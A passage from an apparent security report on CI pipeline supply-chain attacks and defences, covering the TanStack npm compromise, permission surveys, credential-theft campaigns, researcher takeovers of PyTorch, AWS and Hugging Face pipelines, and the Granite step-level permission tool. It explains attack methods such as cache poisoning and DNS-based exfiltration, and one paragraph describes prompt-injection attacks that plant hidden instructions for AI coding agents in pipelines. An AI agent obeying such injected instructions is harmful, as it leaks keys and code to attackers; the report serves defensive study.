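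The critics' objection is stronger for a project whose maintainers used to publish by hand and confirm each upload with a second factor, which malware in the pipeline could not have supplied. Such a project loses a safeguard when it automates its releases. However, maintainers' laptops were never especially safe places to publish from, and the axios attackers published from a maintainer's account.

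Trusted publishing also made it harder for the malware to spread. The malware searched infected computers for npm tokens and used them to republish the victim's packages. Maintainers who had moved to trusted publishing and deleted their old tokens had no npm tokens to steal.

A project can now combine trusted publishing with human approval. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that a maintainer can limit a trusted publisher to staging, so that npm rejects any attempt by the workflow to publish directly. A maintainer must then approve the staged release, a step GitHub calls "proof of presence".

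Khan, who had demonstrated cache poisoning two years before the TanStack attack, urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn on staged publishing. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) quotes a developer who called it a "band aid" and thought it would harm security in the long run. Another replied that it eliminates a whole class of attacks in which someone takes over a pipeline and publishes. The TanStack attack supports the reply, because the attacker had everything needed to publish except a maintainer's second factor.

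The doubts about adoption are stronger, because staging is optional and doesn't protect maintainers who never turn it on. It also works only for packages that already exist on npm. The approval command that InfoQ describes handles one staged version at a time, so a release of all 42 Router packages could require 42 approvals. A maintainer who has to do that every few days may start approving releases without checking them.

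### Which of GitHub's changes would have stopped the attack

Between May and July 2026, GitHub released three changes that each block a different part of an attack like TanStack's. They differ in how much a project must do to benefit.

| Change | What it blocks | Effect if TanStack had changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Staged publishing (22 May) | Publishing without a maintainer's approval | None |
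| Safer checkout (18 June) | Fetching a stranger's code into a privileged workflow | None |
| Read-only cache (26 June) | Writing to the release workflow's cache from a stranger's pull request | Attack prevented |

The safer version of GitHub's checkout action, which fetches a project's code, rejects the kind of request that TanStack's size measurement made. GitHub also added this protection to older versions of the action, originally planned for 16 July but released on 20 July, according to the newsletter Main Branch. Workflows that use a broad version, such as "v4", received the change automatically, but GitHub warned that those tied to a commit hash or an exact version would not get it.

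TanStack's workflow specified version 6.0.2, so it would have kept the unsafe behaviour until someone updated it. Specifying an exact version number is a poor compromise here, because an attacker can still move the tag, as happened with tj-actions, and the user doesn't automatically receive a fix like this one.

GitHub had tightened pull_request_target once before the attack. Its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that the trigger would always use the workflow file from a project's main branch. Attackers had been exploiting old branches that still contained faults the maintainers had fixed elsewhere. The change didn't protect TanStack because the fault was in its main branch.

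The cache change would have worked without any action by TanStack. The size measurement job could have restored files from the cache, but GitHub would have blocked it from saving the poisoned ones, and the job would have logged a warning and continued. The release workflow would have started from clean files even though the stranger's code had run.

Even after this change, GitHub lets workflows write to the main branch's cache if they start on a schedule, after a merge or at a collaborator's request. If a project tests its code every night, a malicious dependency could poison the cache during the test, and the release workflow could restore the poisoned files the next morning. GitHub has since added a setting called cache-mode, which lets a project restrict cache access for a single workflow or job. The project could give the nightly test read-only access to the cache, or turn off caching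 for the release workflow.

Restricting network connections would have done less to protect TanStack's packages. GitHub is testing a pipeline firewall whose preview version records outbound connections but doesn't block them. A version that blocked connections would still have had to let the release job reach npm, where the malware published its packages. The firewall would be more useful to a victim such as Grafana, because the malware sent stolen credentials over a messaging network that a build rarely needs to contact.

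npm is also changing what happens when someone installs a package. The malicious TanStack versions started their code through an extra dependency that npm fetched directly from GitHub. npm already had a setting to refuse such dependencies, but it was off by default. A pipeline that installed its packages with npm and had turned the setting on would not have fetched the code that started the malware. GitHub says npm 12 will refuse these dependencies by default and will run a package's installation scripts only if the user has approved them.

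## Measurements: how much access deployed pipelines hold

The attacks on TanStack, LiteLLM and others exposed unsafe settings in a few pipelines, but we can't infer from them how common those settings are. Researchers have tried to find out mainly by collecting workflow files from public GitHub repositories and checking what each file declares. Security companies also counted the results when attackers tried thousands of stolen accounts on a very large number of repositories in late 2026.

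### Workflows that declare no permissions

Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, collected 27,863 workflow files from 7,668 public projects written mainly in Java, Python or C++. Each project had at least ten stars and 50 pipeline runs. They checked a sample of 382 files against ten rules drawn from GitHub's documentation and other guidance. In 71.2% of the files, neither the workflow nor any of its jobs declared permissions for the repository token. If the sample was random, the share in the whole collection is probably between 67% and 76%.

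Abrokwah and Ghaleb conclude that these workflows can write to everything in their repositories, because GitHub gives the token full write access by default. That was the default in April 2021, when GitHub (2021) introduced a setting to change it. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made the default read-only for new owners but left existing enterprises, organisations and repositories unchanged. Unless an administrator has changed the setting, a new repository's default now depends on whether its owner predates the 2023 change.

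| Owner of the new repository | Token for a workflow that declares nothing |
|---|---|
| Personal account | Read-only |
| Independent organisation created since February 2023 | Read-only |
| Independent organisation created earlier | Read and write |
| Organisation within an enterprise | Same as the organisation's setting, which a new organisation inherits from the enterprise |

The age of a repository therefore doesn't show how much access its pipeline has. A company that joined GitHub in 2019 may still give pipelines write access to a repository it creates today.

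GitHub's documentation says administrators can choose between the two defaults. The permissive one lets the token write to the code, packages, pull requests and most other content. The restricted one lets it read the code and basic metadata and do little else. A workflow file doesn't show which default applies, so 71.2% of workflows depend on a setting outsiders can't see. If half of them had the permissive default, about 36% of all workflows would get full write access this way. Abrokwah and Ghaleb acknowledge that leaving out permissions is acceptable where an organisation enforces a read-only token.

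*Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, by Huang and Lin, gives a better indication of real write access. It compares the same 18,938 workflows, from 5,246 popular and active repositories, in December 2022 and September 2024. The share that declared no permissions fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. All the repositories were created before 2023, so GitHub's new default did not apply to them. The 74.9% therefore still had full write access unless the repository owners had chosen the restricted setting.

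Developers are also slow to fix old files. At the pace in Huang and Lin's comparison, the last of these workflows would declare permissions in about 2038. The comparison leaves out workflows that developers added or deleted between the two dates, so it doesn't show whether they write new ones more carefully. It also measures only declared permissions, which can give a job far more access than it needs. Only 9.5% of the workflows set permissions for individual jobs in 2024, up from 6.3%.

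In 2022, Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of workflows had excessive privileges and that 23.7% were vulnerable to malicious pull requests, according to *Action Required* (Kubo, Kanei and colleagues, 2026). GitHub had introduced the permissions setting only a year earlier, and new repositories still got write access by default, so the 99.8% is best read as describing that period. The difference between that figure and the 46.3% of jobs that Moazen and colleagues judged overprivileged doesn't measure progress, because Moazen and colleagues counted jobs instead of workflows and used a different test.

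### Outside code in single-job pipelines

Few workflows can keep secrets and third-party actions in separate jobs, because most have only one job. Abrokwah and Ghaleb found a median of one job in all three languages, and 92.9% of workflows used at least one external action. External actions here probably include GitHub's own component for fetching code, which is less worrying than a third party's. Many of these workflows only run tests and may hold no valuable secrets. Still, few projects seem to separate building from publishing as TanStack would have needed to.

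Most projects also let the owners of those actions change the code later. In Abrokwah and Ghaleb's sample, only 6.3% of workflows referred to any action by its commit hash. The share was 15.8% for Java projects and 2.7% for Python projects. Huang and Lin found that the share of workflows using an action from a creator GitHub had not verified, without a commit hash, fell only from 42% to 40% in nearly two years.

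None of the 382 sampled workflows used the risky pull_request_target trigger in a way that exposed its privileges to strangers' code. However, a sample of that size could contain no cases even if the true share were as high as about 0.8%, which would be about 220 files in the full collection. TanStack lost control of 42 packages through just one such workflow, so the mistake matters even if it is rare.

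Kubo and colleagues investigated why developers don't follow GitHub's advice. They examined 338,812 public repositories for five recommended practices, including pinning actions and requiring particular people to review changes to sensitive files. Adoption ranged from 0.6% to 52.9%, depending on the practice. In their survey of 102 developers, 71.6% of those who had not adopted the least-known practice did not know about it, and 25.3% mentioned the burden of maintenance. If so many developers don't know about a precaution, GitHub can probably achieve more by changing a default than by publishing more advice.

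### Trusted publishing and stored keys

Two measurements from 2026 seem to conflict on how many packages have stopped using stored publishing tokens. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled packages from five registries. About 43% of the npm packages and 40% of the PyPI packages had at least one release with a provenance attestation. On crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, 13% had at least one release uploaded through trusted publishing. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) reports attestations for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, depending on the registry.

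Most of the gap comes from which packages each study counts. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, a condition that only 13.7% of randomly chosen candidates met in one of the samples. The lower figures cover the latest version of every package in a registry, including packages that nobody has updated for years. If 13.7% of packages are active, 40% of those have attestations and no other packages do, the overall share is 0.137 × 0.40, or about 5.5%. The two sets of figures are therefore compatible, and the higher one is more relevant to software that people are still releasing.

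Neither figure counts pipelines that have no publishing token. An npm project can attach an attestation to a release that it uploads with a stored token, and a project that has switched to trusted publishing may have left its old token working. A scan of 152,000 repositories behind Python packages gives a more direct count, though its results here come second-hand from a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. About 44,000 of the repositories (29%) still used stored tokens instead of trusted publishing. The scan used Zizmor, the program Grafana adopted, and also reported excessive permissions in 102,000 repositories (67%). The 67% has the same weakness as the 71.2%, because Zizmor reads workflow files and can't detect a repository's default permissions.

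Stored cloud keys are harder to count. An outsider can read the names of the secrets that a public workflow uses, but can't see what else the project has stored or what each key permits. Some of the best numbers come from attackers who searched for those names. GhostAction, the campaign that planted its own workflows in 2025, returned a year later. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) gives GitGuardian's count for September 2026, when the attackers planted workflows in 772 public repositories and targeted 2,577 secrets, or 3.3 per repository, including keys for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. In the 2025 wave, they stole 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories, about 4.1 each. These averages don't describe GitHub as a whole, because every repository was accessible to someone whose credentials had already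 leaked.

### What the wfx-loot numbers count

On 10 November 2026, an attacker began using a large collection of stolen GitHub credentials in a campaign that the security company Aikido named wfx-loot. In each repository an account could reach, the attacker first opened a harmless documentation pull request to confirm that the credentials gave write access. Where conditions were right, the attacker then added a script that stole the pipeline's secrets, removed the script within about a minute and deleted the record of the run. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) and *wfx-loot* (Bailey, 2026) report Aikido's counts.

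| Count | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 4,837 | Compromised accounts that opened the harmless pull requests |
| 61,764 | Repositories in which they opened one |
| 10,431 | Pull requests in repositories that the account did not own |
| At least 1,835 | Repositories in which the stealer ran |

The stealer is known to have run in about 3% of the repositories the attacker tested, but the headline on Zorz's article and the title of Aikido's report, *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*, both say that it hit tens of thousands. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* is more accurate, because an attacker can target a repository without stealing anything from it. In the other 97% of the tested repositories, researchers know only that someone with a stolen account opened a pull request. The owner should still revoke the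 account's credentials, but has no particular reason to think the pipeline's secrets were stolen.

StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* counted more than 63,000 of these pull requests by 12 November. It explains that the attacker added the stealer only where the account's permissions and the repository's setup would let it run, and it puts the number of such repositories in the thousands. The count of 1,835 is probably too low, because the attacker deleted the evidence and may have entered private repositories that researchers can't search.

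The numbers are useful mainly as a measure of how much the developers' accounts could reach. Each account opened pull requests in about 13 repositories on average, and 17% of the pull requests were in repositories that belonged to somebody else. An organisation may therefore protect its own staff's accounts well and still be exposed through an outside contributor's. The 3% is not an estimate of how many pipelines have excess access, because abandoned repositories with no workflow lower it, as do busy ones whose owners revoked the stolen credentials in time.

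Narrower cloud permissions would have limited what the attacker could do afterwards. According to Zorz, the script used stolen credentials to create long-lived Amazon keys and could change a role so that any Amazon customer could use it. A job that deploys a website does not need to create keys or decide who else may use its role. The script also added trust rules to Microsoft cloud applications. Until someone removed those rules, workflows in the compromised repository could still sign in, even after the owner had replaced every stolen token.

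### GhostAction's numbers count planted workflows

GhostAction's October wave produced very similar headlines a month earlier, but its figures measure something different. On 8 October, the attackers used two open-source maintainers' accounts to add a malicious workflow to repositories, 27 through one account and 318 through the other. The larger batch took 16 minutes. The Hacker News reports that by the next day the security company Socket had found more than 500 accounts that committed the workflow to tens of thousands of repositories. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) has a much smaller number in its title, perhaps because it refers only to the two maintainers' repositories.

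Here the attackers had put the stealer into the repositories, which is more serious than opening a harmless pull request. But a planted workflow steals nothing until it runs. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Socket confirmed runs in affected repositories and had seen no resulting malicious packages on PyPI or crates.io. Socket's count of planted workflows can't be compared with Aikido's 1,835, which covers only repositories where the stealer ran, or with the 218 repositories that leaked secrets through tj-actions.

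Adding the campaigns together would count some victims more than once. Zorz reports that in more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker put the stealer into workflow files that GhostAction had planted. Aikido thinks different people probably ran the two campaigns, so stolen credentials apparently stayed usable long enough for a second group to find them.

Some hijacked accounts were useful to attackers even without any secrets. *React2STEAL Exploits React2Shell via GitHub Actions* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a November campaign that used workflows in hijacked accounts to break into outside web servers through a known flaw. The attackers wanted to use GitHub's computers, so removing secrets from those pipelines would not have affected the attacks on the servers.

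### Why a stolen account can defeat limits in a workflow file

A workflow's permissions are in the same file as its commands. Anyone who can edit that file can change both, or add another workflow with no limits. Giving a test job read-only access therefore restricts the third-party code in that job, but not an intruder who has a developer's account.

The Gheist campaign shows how little the file's permissions matter to such an intruder. In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) recovered more than 13,500 branches that the attackers had created since September 2026 through more than 850 accounts. Each branch contained a workflow that tried to print the repository's secrets in its log. The workflow gave its repository token no permissions, the strictest setting GitHub offers, but that setting restricts only the token and did not protect the stored secrets the attackers wanted. A survey that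 treats declared permissions as good practice would have counted every one of these malicious files as following it.

A read-only default doesn't stop this kind of intruder either, because it applies only when the workflow file sets no permissions. When GitHub introduced the setting in 2021, it told developers whose workflows needed more access to request it in the file, and an attacker who writes the file can do the same.

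A limit holds only if it is set somewhere the stolen account cannot change. For example, a cloud provider can refuse credentials to jobs on unexpected branches. Some of the organisations Gheist attacked had their own workflows run on the attackers' new branches and obtain Amazon roles, so the conditions on those roles must have accepted such branches. Requiring the main branch would have kept those runs from getting the roles, but it would not have been enough against GhostAction, which committed its workflow to the main branch.

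An organisation can cover that case by requiring a second person to approve changes to workflow files. Kubo and colleagues cite GhostAction as a reason to use GitHub's feature for assigning reviewers to particular files. The protection is weaker if the stolen account owns the repository, since an owner can usually turn such rules off. About 83% of the wfx-loot pull requests were in the accounts' own repositories. The wfx-loot script could also forge passing test results to get past rules that require them.

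On 28 July 2026, GitHub also began holding suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. McCarthy and Ramati found that this had stopped every public Gheist run they checked. It evidently doesn't catch every malicious run, because GhostAction and wfx-loot runs succeeded later. It also doesn't cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines, and the audit logs recorded Gheist runs finishing there.

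In all three credential-theft campaigns, keeping fewer secrets in each repository would have limited the theft of stored secrets. Narrower developer credentials would also have limited it, since an account token that works in only one repository can't be used to attack the other twelve. Stricter token permissions in existing workflow files would not have affected the theft.

### Private repositories and AI developers

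Almost all of these measurements come from public repositories, where outsiders can see only some of the relevant information. Kubo and colleagues had to exclude six of GitHub's 16 recommended practices because public data doesn't show whether a project follows them. None of the studies based on workflow files could determine which permissions a job actually used or what its stored keys would give access to.

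Private pipelines could be safer or more dangerous than public ones. Kubo and colleagues found that repositories owned by organisations tended to follow more of GitHub's advice, and a company can enforce a read-only default that doesn't appear in any workflow file. But companies also deploy their products from private repositories, so these are likely to hold more valuable keys. In some private organisations that Gheist entered, McCarthy and Ramati saw someone use the organisation's cloud credentials hours later to list the contents of its secrets store.

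Most counts of the 2026 campaigns come from companies that sell pipeline security and benefit from large numbers. Anyone could check the number of wfx-loot pull requests by searching GitHub, and Aikido's and StepSecurity's totals are close. The number of repositories in which the stealer ran is harder to check because the attacker deleted the runs.

We don't know whether the 71.2% holds for companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The studies sampled public projects, and companies that train models keep the pipelines that can read their weights in private repositories. LiteLLM, Cline, Amazon and OpenAI have each described a pipeline with too much access, but only after an attack or a researcher's report exposed it.

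## Experiments: researchers' takeovers and tests of tighter permissions

Security researchers have taken over some well-known pipelines to find out how far an intruder could get from inside, which surveys of workflow files can't show. They stopped before doing any harm, told the owners and, unlike attackers, published what they could have reached. Other researchers have tested tools that find or remove excess access.

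### CodeBreach: a build token with administrator rights

After an attacker took a GitHub token from the pipeline of the Amazon Q extension in July 2025, the security company Wiz checked whether other Amazon projects had the same weakness. Wiz's *CodeBreach* identifies four active AWS repositories that built pull requests automatically in CodeBuild. One contained the software kit that JavaScript programs use to call AWS. Wiz found this kit in 66% of the cloud environments it analysed. The AWS Console, where customers manage their accounts, also uses it.

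Each AWS project listed the GitHub account numbers of its approved developers, and CodeBuild was supposed to build only their pull requests. But the filter checked whether an account's number contained an approved number, not whether the two were equal. GitHub assigns account numbers in sequence, so a new one containing a given six-digit number comes up about every five days, by Wiz's estimate. Wiz registered an account with such a number, and CodeBuild built its pull request.

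Wiz obtained an automation account's personal access token from that build. The account was an administrator of the repository. The token didn't carry all of the account's rights, but it could change who had access to the repository, so Wiz used it to make one of its own accounts an administrator. Wiz could then have changed the main branch, approved any pull request and taken the repository's secrets. The project released a new version every week, so malicious code could have reached users within days. The token also gave administrator rights over several related repositories, three of them private. Wiz stopped there and reported the problem on 25 August 2025.

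AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that the flaw affected four repositories and that AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours. AWS replaced credentials and found no sign in its logs that anyone else had used the flaw. After the Amazon Q attack, AWS had made credentials in a build's memory harder to read, but that protection had missed one program, so AWS added further protection. AWS also gave CodeBuild an option to hold a stranger's build until someone approves it.

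As with Amazon Q, a token limited to what a test build needs would have prevented the takeover, although Wiz could still have run code on the build machine. The correct filter would also have stopped Wiz, but it would have protected the project less well, because an approved developer might add a malicious package by mistake, and that package could then steal the token during the build.

The automation account also published the project's releases, which probably explains why it had so many permissions. AWS could have used one account for testing and another for publishing. Wiz recommends a separate token for each CodeBuild project, with only the permissions that project needs. AWS has not said whether the replacement token has fewer permissions than the old one.

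Wiz did not take over the other three repositories, but it says the same flaw exposed the credentials of three more GitHub accounts, including one employee's personal account. An employee's account is a particularly poor choice for a pipeline because it may have access to projects unrelated to the build.

### PyTorch: strangers' tests on a shared machine

Two older takeovers involved AI projects. In 2023, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski got into the pipeline of PyTorch, a framework many AI developers use to build and train models. They published the research on 11 January 2024. Wiz's *pytorch github misconfiguration* (2024) lists the cause as misconfigured software.

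PyTorch ran some of its tests on its own machines, which stayed on between jobs. SecurityWeek explained that an outsider could become a contributor through a pull request and then run workflows on these machines without approval. Khan and Stawinski became contributors by correcting a typo.

The researchers kept control of the machine after their own job ended, and other jobs then ran on it with credentials. One job had a repository token with write access, which the researchers used to add Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release. They also used the token to start other workflows, through which they obtained two personal access tokens and a set of Amazon keys. The personal tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories, with administrator rights over several, and the Amazon keys allowed uploads of PyTorch releases.

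The first token came from a job in a workflow that ran periodic tests, which should rarely need to edit a release or start another workflow. With a read-only token, the researchers could have done neither. But several PyTorch workflows used tokens with write access, so the project would have had to narrow the token permissions of every job that shared a machine with strangers' code. Giving each job a clean machine would have been a simpler way to prevent the takeover, because no later jobs would have run on the machine the researchers controlled. Narrower personal tokens would only have limited the damage.

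The researchers reported the problem to Meta's bug bounty programme in August 2023. Meta said in October that it considered the problem mitigated, and paid them $5,500 in December. Stawinski recommended requiring approval before any outsider's workflow runs. PyTorch added other controls instead, which the researchers had not examined closely enough to judge.

### Hugging Face: a bot that could propose changes to any model

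The closest public evidence on model registries concerns a service that converted models on Hugging Face. The security company HiddenLayer published research on it on 21 February 2024. Some model files can run code when loaded, so Hugging Face had developed Safetensors, a safer format that stores only weights, and offered the service to convert existing models. Anyone could enter the name of a public model, whoever owned it. The service loaded and converted the file, and a bot then opened a pull request offering the result to the owner.

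Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service had to load a model file before converting it, so a malicious file could run code inside the service's container. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that the same container held the token for the service's bot, which could propose changes to any repository on the site.

HiddenLayer ran its own code on the live service and confirmed that the code could contact an outside server. It did not take the token or send a false proposal to another owner. It also argued that an attacker could stay in the service and alter every model converted afterwards, but it tested this on its own imitation of the service. The research shows that an attacker could have reached the token, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could have altered a long series of other people's models.

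The bot could not overwrite a model by itself, because the owner had to accept its pull request. This limit was useful, but owners seem to have trusted the bot. One Google model with 3.8 million downloads in a month had only one accepted pull request, which came from the bot. An owner could not have checked the new weights by eye, but could have used a program to compare them with the old ones. The two should match after an honest conversion.

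The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. HiddenLayer looked at the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft, and found that those with accepted changes from the bot had over 16 million downloads in a month. These figures indicate how many people a false proposal might have reached. HiddenLayer saw no sign that anyone had tampered with the Google model.

A job that converts a model doesn't need a token for every repository on the site. Hugging Face could have loaded each model in a fresh container without the token and opened the pull request from a separate container. A malicious model could then have corrupted only its own conversion, not other people's models, and its owner could already upload anything to that repository. HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, but did not report a fix.

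The case provides less evidence about theft. HiddenLayer warned that an attacker inside the service could steal the tokens of users who converted private models, then use them to read everything those users could read. It did not test this, and the case did not involve any company's unreleased weights.

### Can a scanner find excess permissions?

To avoid such takeovers, a project first has to find its excess access. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared nine open-source programs that search workflow files for security faults. They ran the programs on 2,722 workflows from 388 popular repositories owned by nine large technology companies. Four programs look for excess permissions, and their results differed widely.

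| Scanner | Workflows flagged for excess permissions | Share of all workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 1,600 | 59% |
| Zizmor | 1,046 | 38% |
| Poutine | 47 | 1.7% |
| Actionlint | 24 | 0.9% |

The programs apply different tests. Scorecard reports workflows that don't declare permissions at the top of the file, even if they do no harm. Zizmor also checks the settings of individual jobs. Poutine checks permissions only in dangerous situations, such as when a stranger can start the workflow.

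To check the results, the researchers labelled 54 of the workflows by hand and found excess permissions in 31 of them, or 57%. Scorecard's figure of 59% is close, but partly because its mistakes cancel out. The researchers give its accuracy as a combined figure covering excess permissions, risky triggers, and places where outside text could run as a command. The 54 workflows contained 52 of these faults. Judging by its scores, Scorecard found about 31 of them, missed 21 and reported another 20 that weren't there. Poutine found two, and Zizmor found about 37, but more than half of Zizmor's reports were wrong.

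Scanners were much better at finding actions that a workflow doesn't pin to a commit hash. Three specialised programs found between 73% and 90% of them with almost no false reports. A scanner can check in the file whether a reference is a hash, but judging a permission requires information about what each step will do. Zizmor reported excessive permissions in 67% of Python projects' repositories, and that figure may therefore be too high, although the program's error rate here also covers other faults.

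The developer also has to fix whatever a scanner finds, and GitHub's permission settings allow only a partial fix because they apply to whole jobs.

### Granite: permissions for each step

Moazen and colleagues built Granite to remove that restriction. It gives each step its own permissions and enforces them while the job runs.

A separate program, the controller, keeps the real repository token in its own container, so the steps never receive it. Just before a step starts, Granite gives it a substitute token that works only until the step ends. When the step sends a request to GitHub, the controller identifies the step, works out which permission the request needs and checks whether that step may use it. If so, the controller replaces the substitute with the real token and forwards the request. Otherwise it returns an error and records the reason in the workflow's log. Code that bypasses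 the controller can send GitHub only the substitute, which GitHub rejects.

Granite can draft the permissions for the developer by running the workflow without blocking anything and recording what each step uses. The developer then reviews and approves the list. If an action is already malicious during these runs, the list will also include the permissions it misuses, so the researchers recommend starting with trusted versions of actions.

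### What the 46.3% measures

Moazen and colleagues' figure of 46.3% for overprivileged jobs comes from 12,915 jobs in 500 workflows from the most popular repositories. That averages nearly 26 jobs per workflow, but the typical workflow has only one, so a few very large workflows probably contributed most of the jobs.

The researchers looked up the permissions each action needs in a database from the company StepSecurity. They counted a job as overprivileged if one step needed a permission that another did not. Of the 6,175 jobs with at least two steps whose needs the database listed, 5,986 (97%) were overprivileged. The other 6,740 jobs had at most one such step. The count is based on what steps need rather than what developers declared, so the 5,986 jobs would be overprivileged even if every developer gave each job exactly the permissions it needed.

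Much of that excess is harmless in a public repository. When the researchers ran 39 of the overprivileged jobs with Granite, they confirmed excess access in 38. After they left out three read permissions that any visitor to a public repository already has, only 14 of the 39 (36%) still had excess access. If the same share applied to the whole sample, about 17% of all jobs would have excess that matters in a public repository. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 39 jobs for variety, not at random. In a private repository, the three read permissions would also count as excess.

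### Attacks blocked, jobs broken and time added

The researchers wrote ten attacks and ran them on private copies of eight real projects, including Node.js and axios. In each attack, a modified action misused a permission that only another step needed, for example to plant a backdoor, approve a pull request or dismiss security alerts. All ten succeeded on the ordinary runner software, but Granite blocked them all, including seven in which the malicious code also tried to bypass it.

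The same team designed the attacks and the defence, so the result is better evidence that Granite works as intended than that nobody can defeat it. Granite can't stop a compromised action from misusing a permission that its own step needs, but it leaves fewer actions with dangerous permissions. In 42 overprivileged jobs from 20 projects, an average of six steps per job had write access and only one needed it.

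The researchers tested whether Granite breaks ordinary work by running 48 jobs that used 127 different third-party actions. Eight failed with or without Granite, for reasons such as a missing container image. Of the other 40, Granite broke one, which built a container image through the machine's own Docker service. Granite blocks that service because a step could use it to escape from its container and reach the controller.

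One failure in 40 is encouraging, but the researchers ran this test in the mode that only records requests, so it doesn't show how often Granite would later block a request that a job needs. For example, some actions open a pull request only when files have changed, so they might never use that permission during the trial runs. Granite would then block a legitimate request until someone updated the list. Developers also have to repeat the trial runs after they rearrange a job's steps.

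Copying permissions from a database would avoid the trial runs but would be less accurate. The researchers compared 178 uses of actions. StepSecurity's database covered 123 of them, and its permissions matched Granite's in 105. Some of the other entries lacked a permission that the step used, so enforcing them would have broken the job.

Steps took an average of 7.9% longer when Granite was enforcing permissions and 16.5% longer when it was recording them. Few developers would notice the smaller delay. A bigger obstacle is that Granite runs only on an organisation's own runners, because outsiders can't modify the ones GitHub hosts. GitHub acknowledged the benefits of step-level permissions but told the researchers it was concentrating on pinning actions, including nested ones, to fixed versions.

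### Credentials that Granite doesn't control

Granite protects the repository token, which also gives access to GitHub's own container registry. It does not control stored secrets, personal access tokens or short-lived identity tokens, which were the credentials that mattered in many of the cases in this report.

| Case | Credential taken or exposed | Would Granite have controlled it? |
|---|---|---|
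| Coinbase, 2025 | Repository token with write access | Yes |
| Other users of changed-files, 2025 | Mostly repository tokens, with some cloud keys and personal tokens | Only the repository tokens |
| PyTorch, 2023 | A repository token, then personal tokens and Amazon keys | Only the repository token |
| AWS, 2025 | Personal access token in CodeBuild | No |
| Hugging Face, 2024 | The conversion bot's token | No |
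| TanStack, 2026 | Identity token that npm accepted | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stored publishing tokens | No |

Restricting the first token might have been enough to prevent the PyTorch takeover, because the researchers used it to reach the other tokens. For users of changed-files, Granite would have covered the most common kind of secret but not the kind that stays valid longest.

Moazen and colleagues also could not run jobs that need outside secrets, so they left those jobs out of their compatibility test. Jobs that publish to a package index or deploy to a cloud usually need such secrets or an identity token. The test therefore provides little evidence about the jobs attackers most want to control.

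Pipelines that run AI agents have a similar gap. *GitInject* (2026) examines attacks that give such agents hidden instructions, as happened in the research on Cline. One defence is a setting that stops GitHub's checkout action from saving the repository token among the project's files. It removes no functionality, but it doesn't protect the key that the pipeline uses to call the AI model, and one attack recovered such a key from elsewhere on the runner. Another attack relied partly on the agent running commands, and removing that ability blocked this part of the attack for agents from all three model providers tested. However, this is a serious loss for workflows that need commands, and the agent might still write a malicious file for a later job to run.

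Granite's design could work for other credentials, and Moazen and colleagues name this as future work. The controller would need rules for the requests that each service accepts. For GitHub, it uses 259 patterns, each linking a type of request to a permission. Someone would have to write and maintain a similar list for each cloud provider, package index and model registry.

The effort could be worthwhile for a model registry, because a controller could enforce distinctions that the registry does not. For example, it could let a conversion step add a version but not move an alias, or let an evaluation step download only one checkpoint. But a malicious evaluation step could still send that checkpoint's weights to another server, because Granite forwards traffic to services other than GitHub without inspecting it.

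### Limits on outbound connections

Blocking unexpected network connections could stop that transfer, whichever credential the job used to get the weights. Researchers have tested these blocks less thoroughly than scanners. Fares and colleagues left the blocks out of their comparison because they wanted programs they could run repeatedly on their own computer, without a live runner or an online service.

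Harden-Runner, the StepSecurity monitoring program that detected the attack on changed-files, can also restrict a job to a list of approved destinations, but two flaws published in 2026 could let data past this block. NVD's *CVE-2026-32947 Detail* describes how malicious code could hide data in the domain names that it asked a permitted service to look up. OSV's *CVE-2026-32946* describes a less common type of lookup that the block did not restrict properly, which StepSecurity fixed in version 2.16.0. An attacker must already be running code in the workflow to use the second flaw, but the block is meant to help in that situation.

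Even a perfect block on outbound traffic would have to allow some destinations that attackers can use. Khan and Stawinski controlled PyTorch's machines through GitHub, which a GitHub runner has to contact to work.

The first Harden-Runner flaw is much more dangerous for passwords than for large models. A thief could send data in the domain names being looked up, each at most 253 characters long, and a typical publishing token would fit in one or two lookups. Even if every character carried a full byte, a one-terabyte checkpoint would need about four billion lookups, which would take 46 days at a thousand per second.
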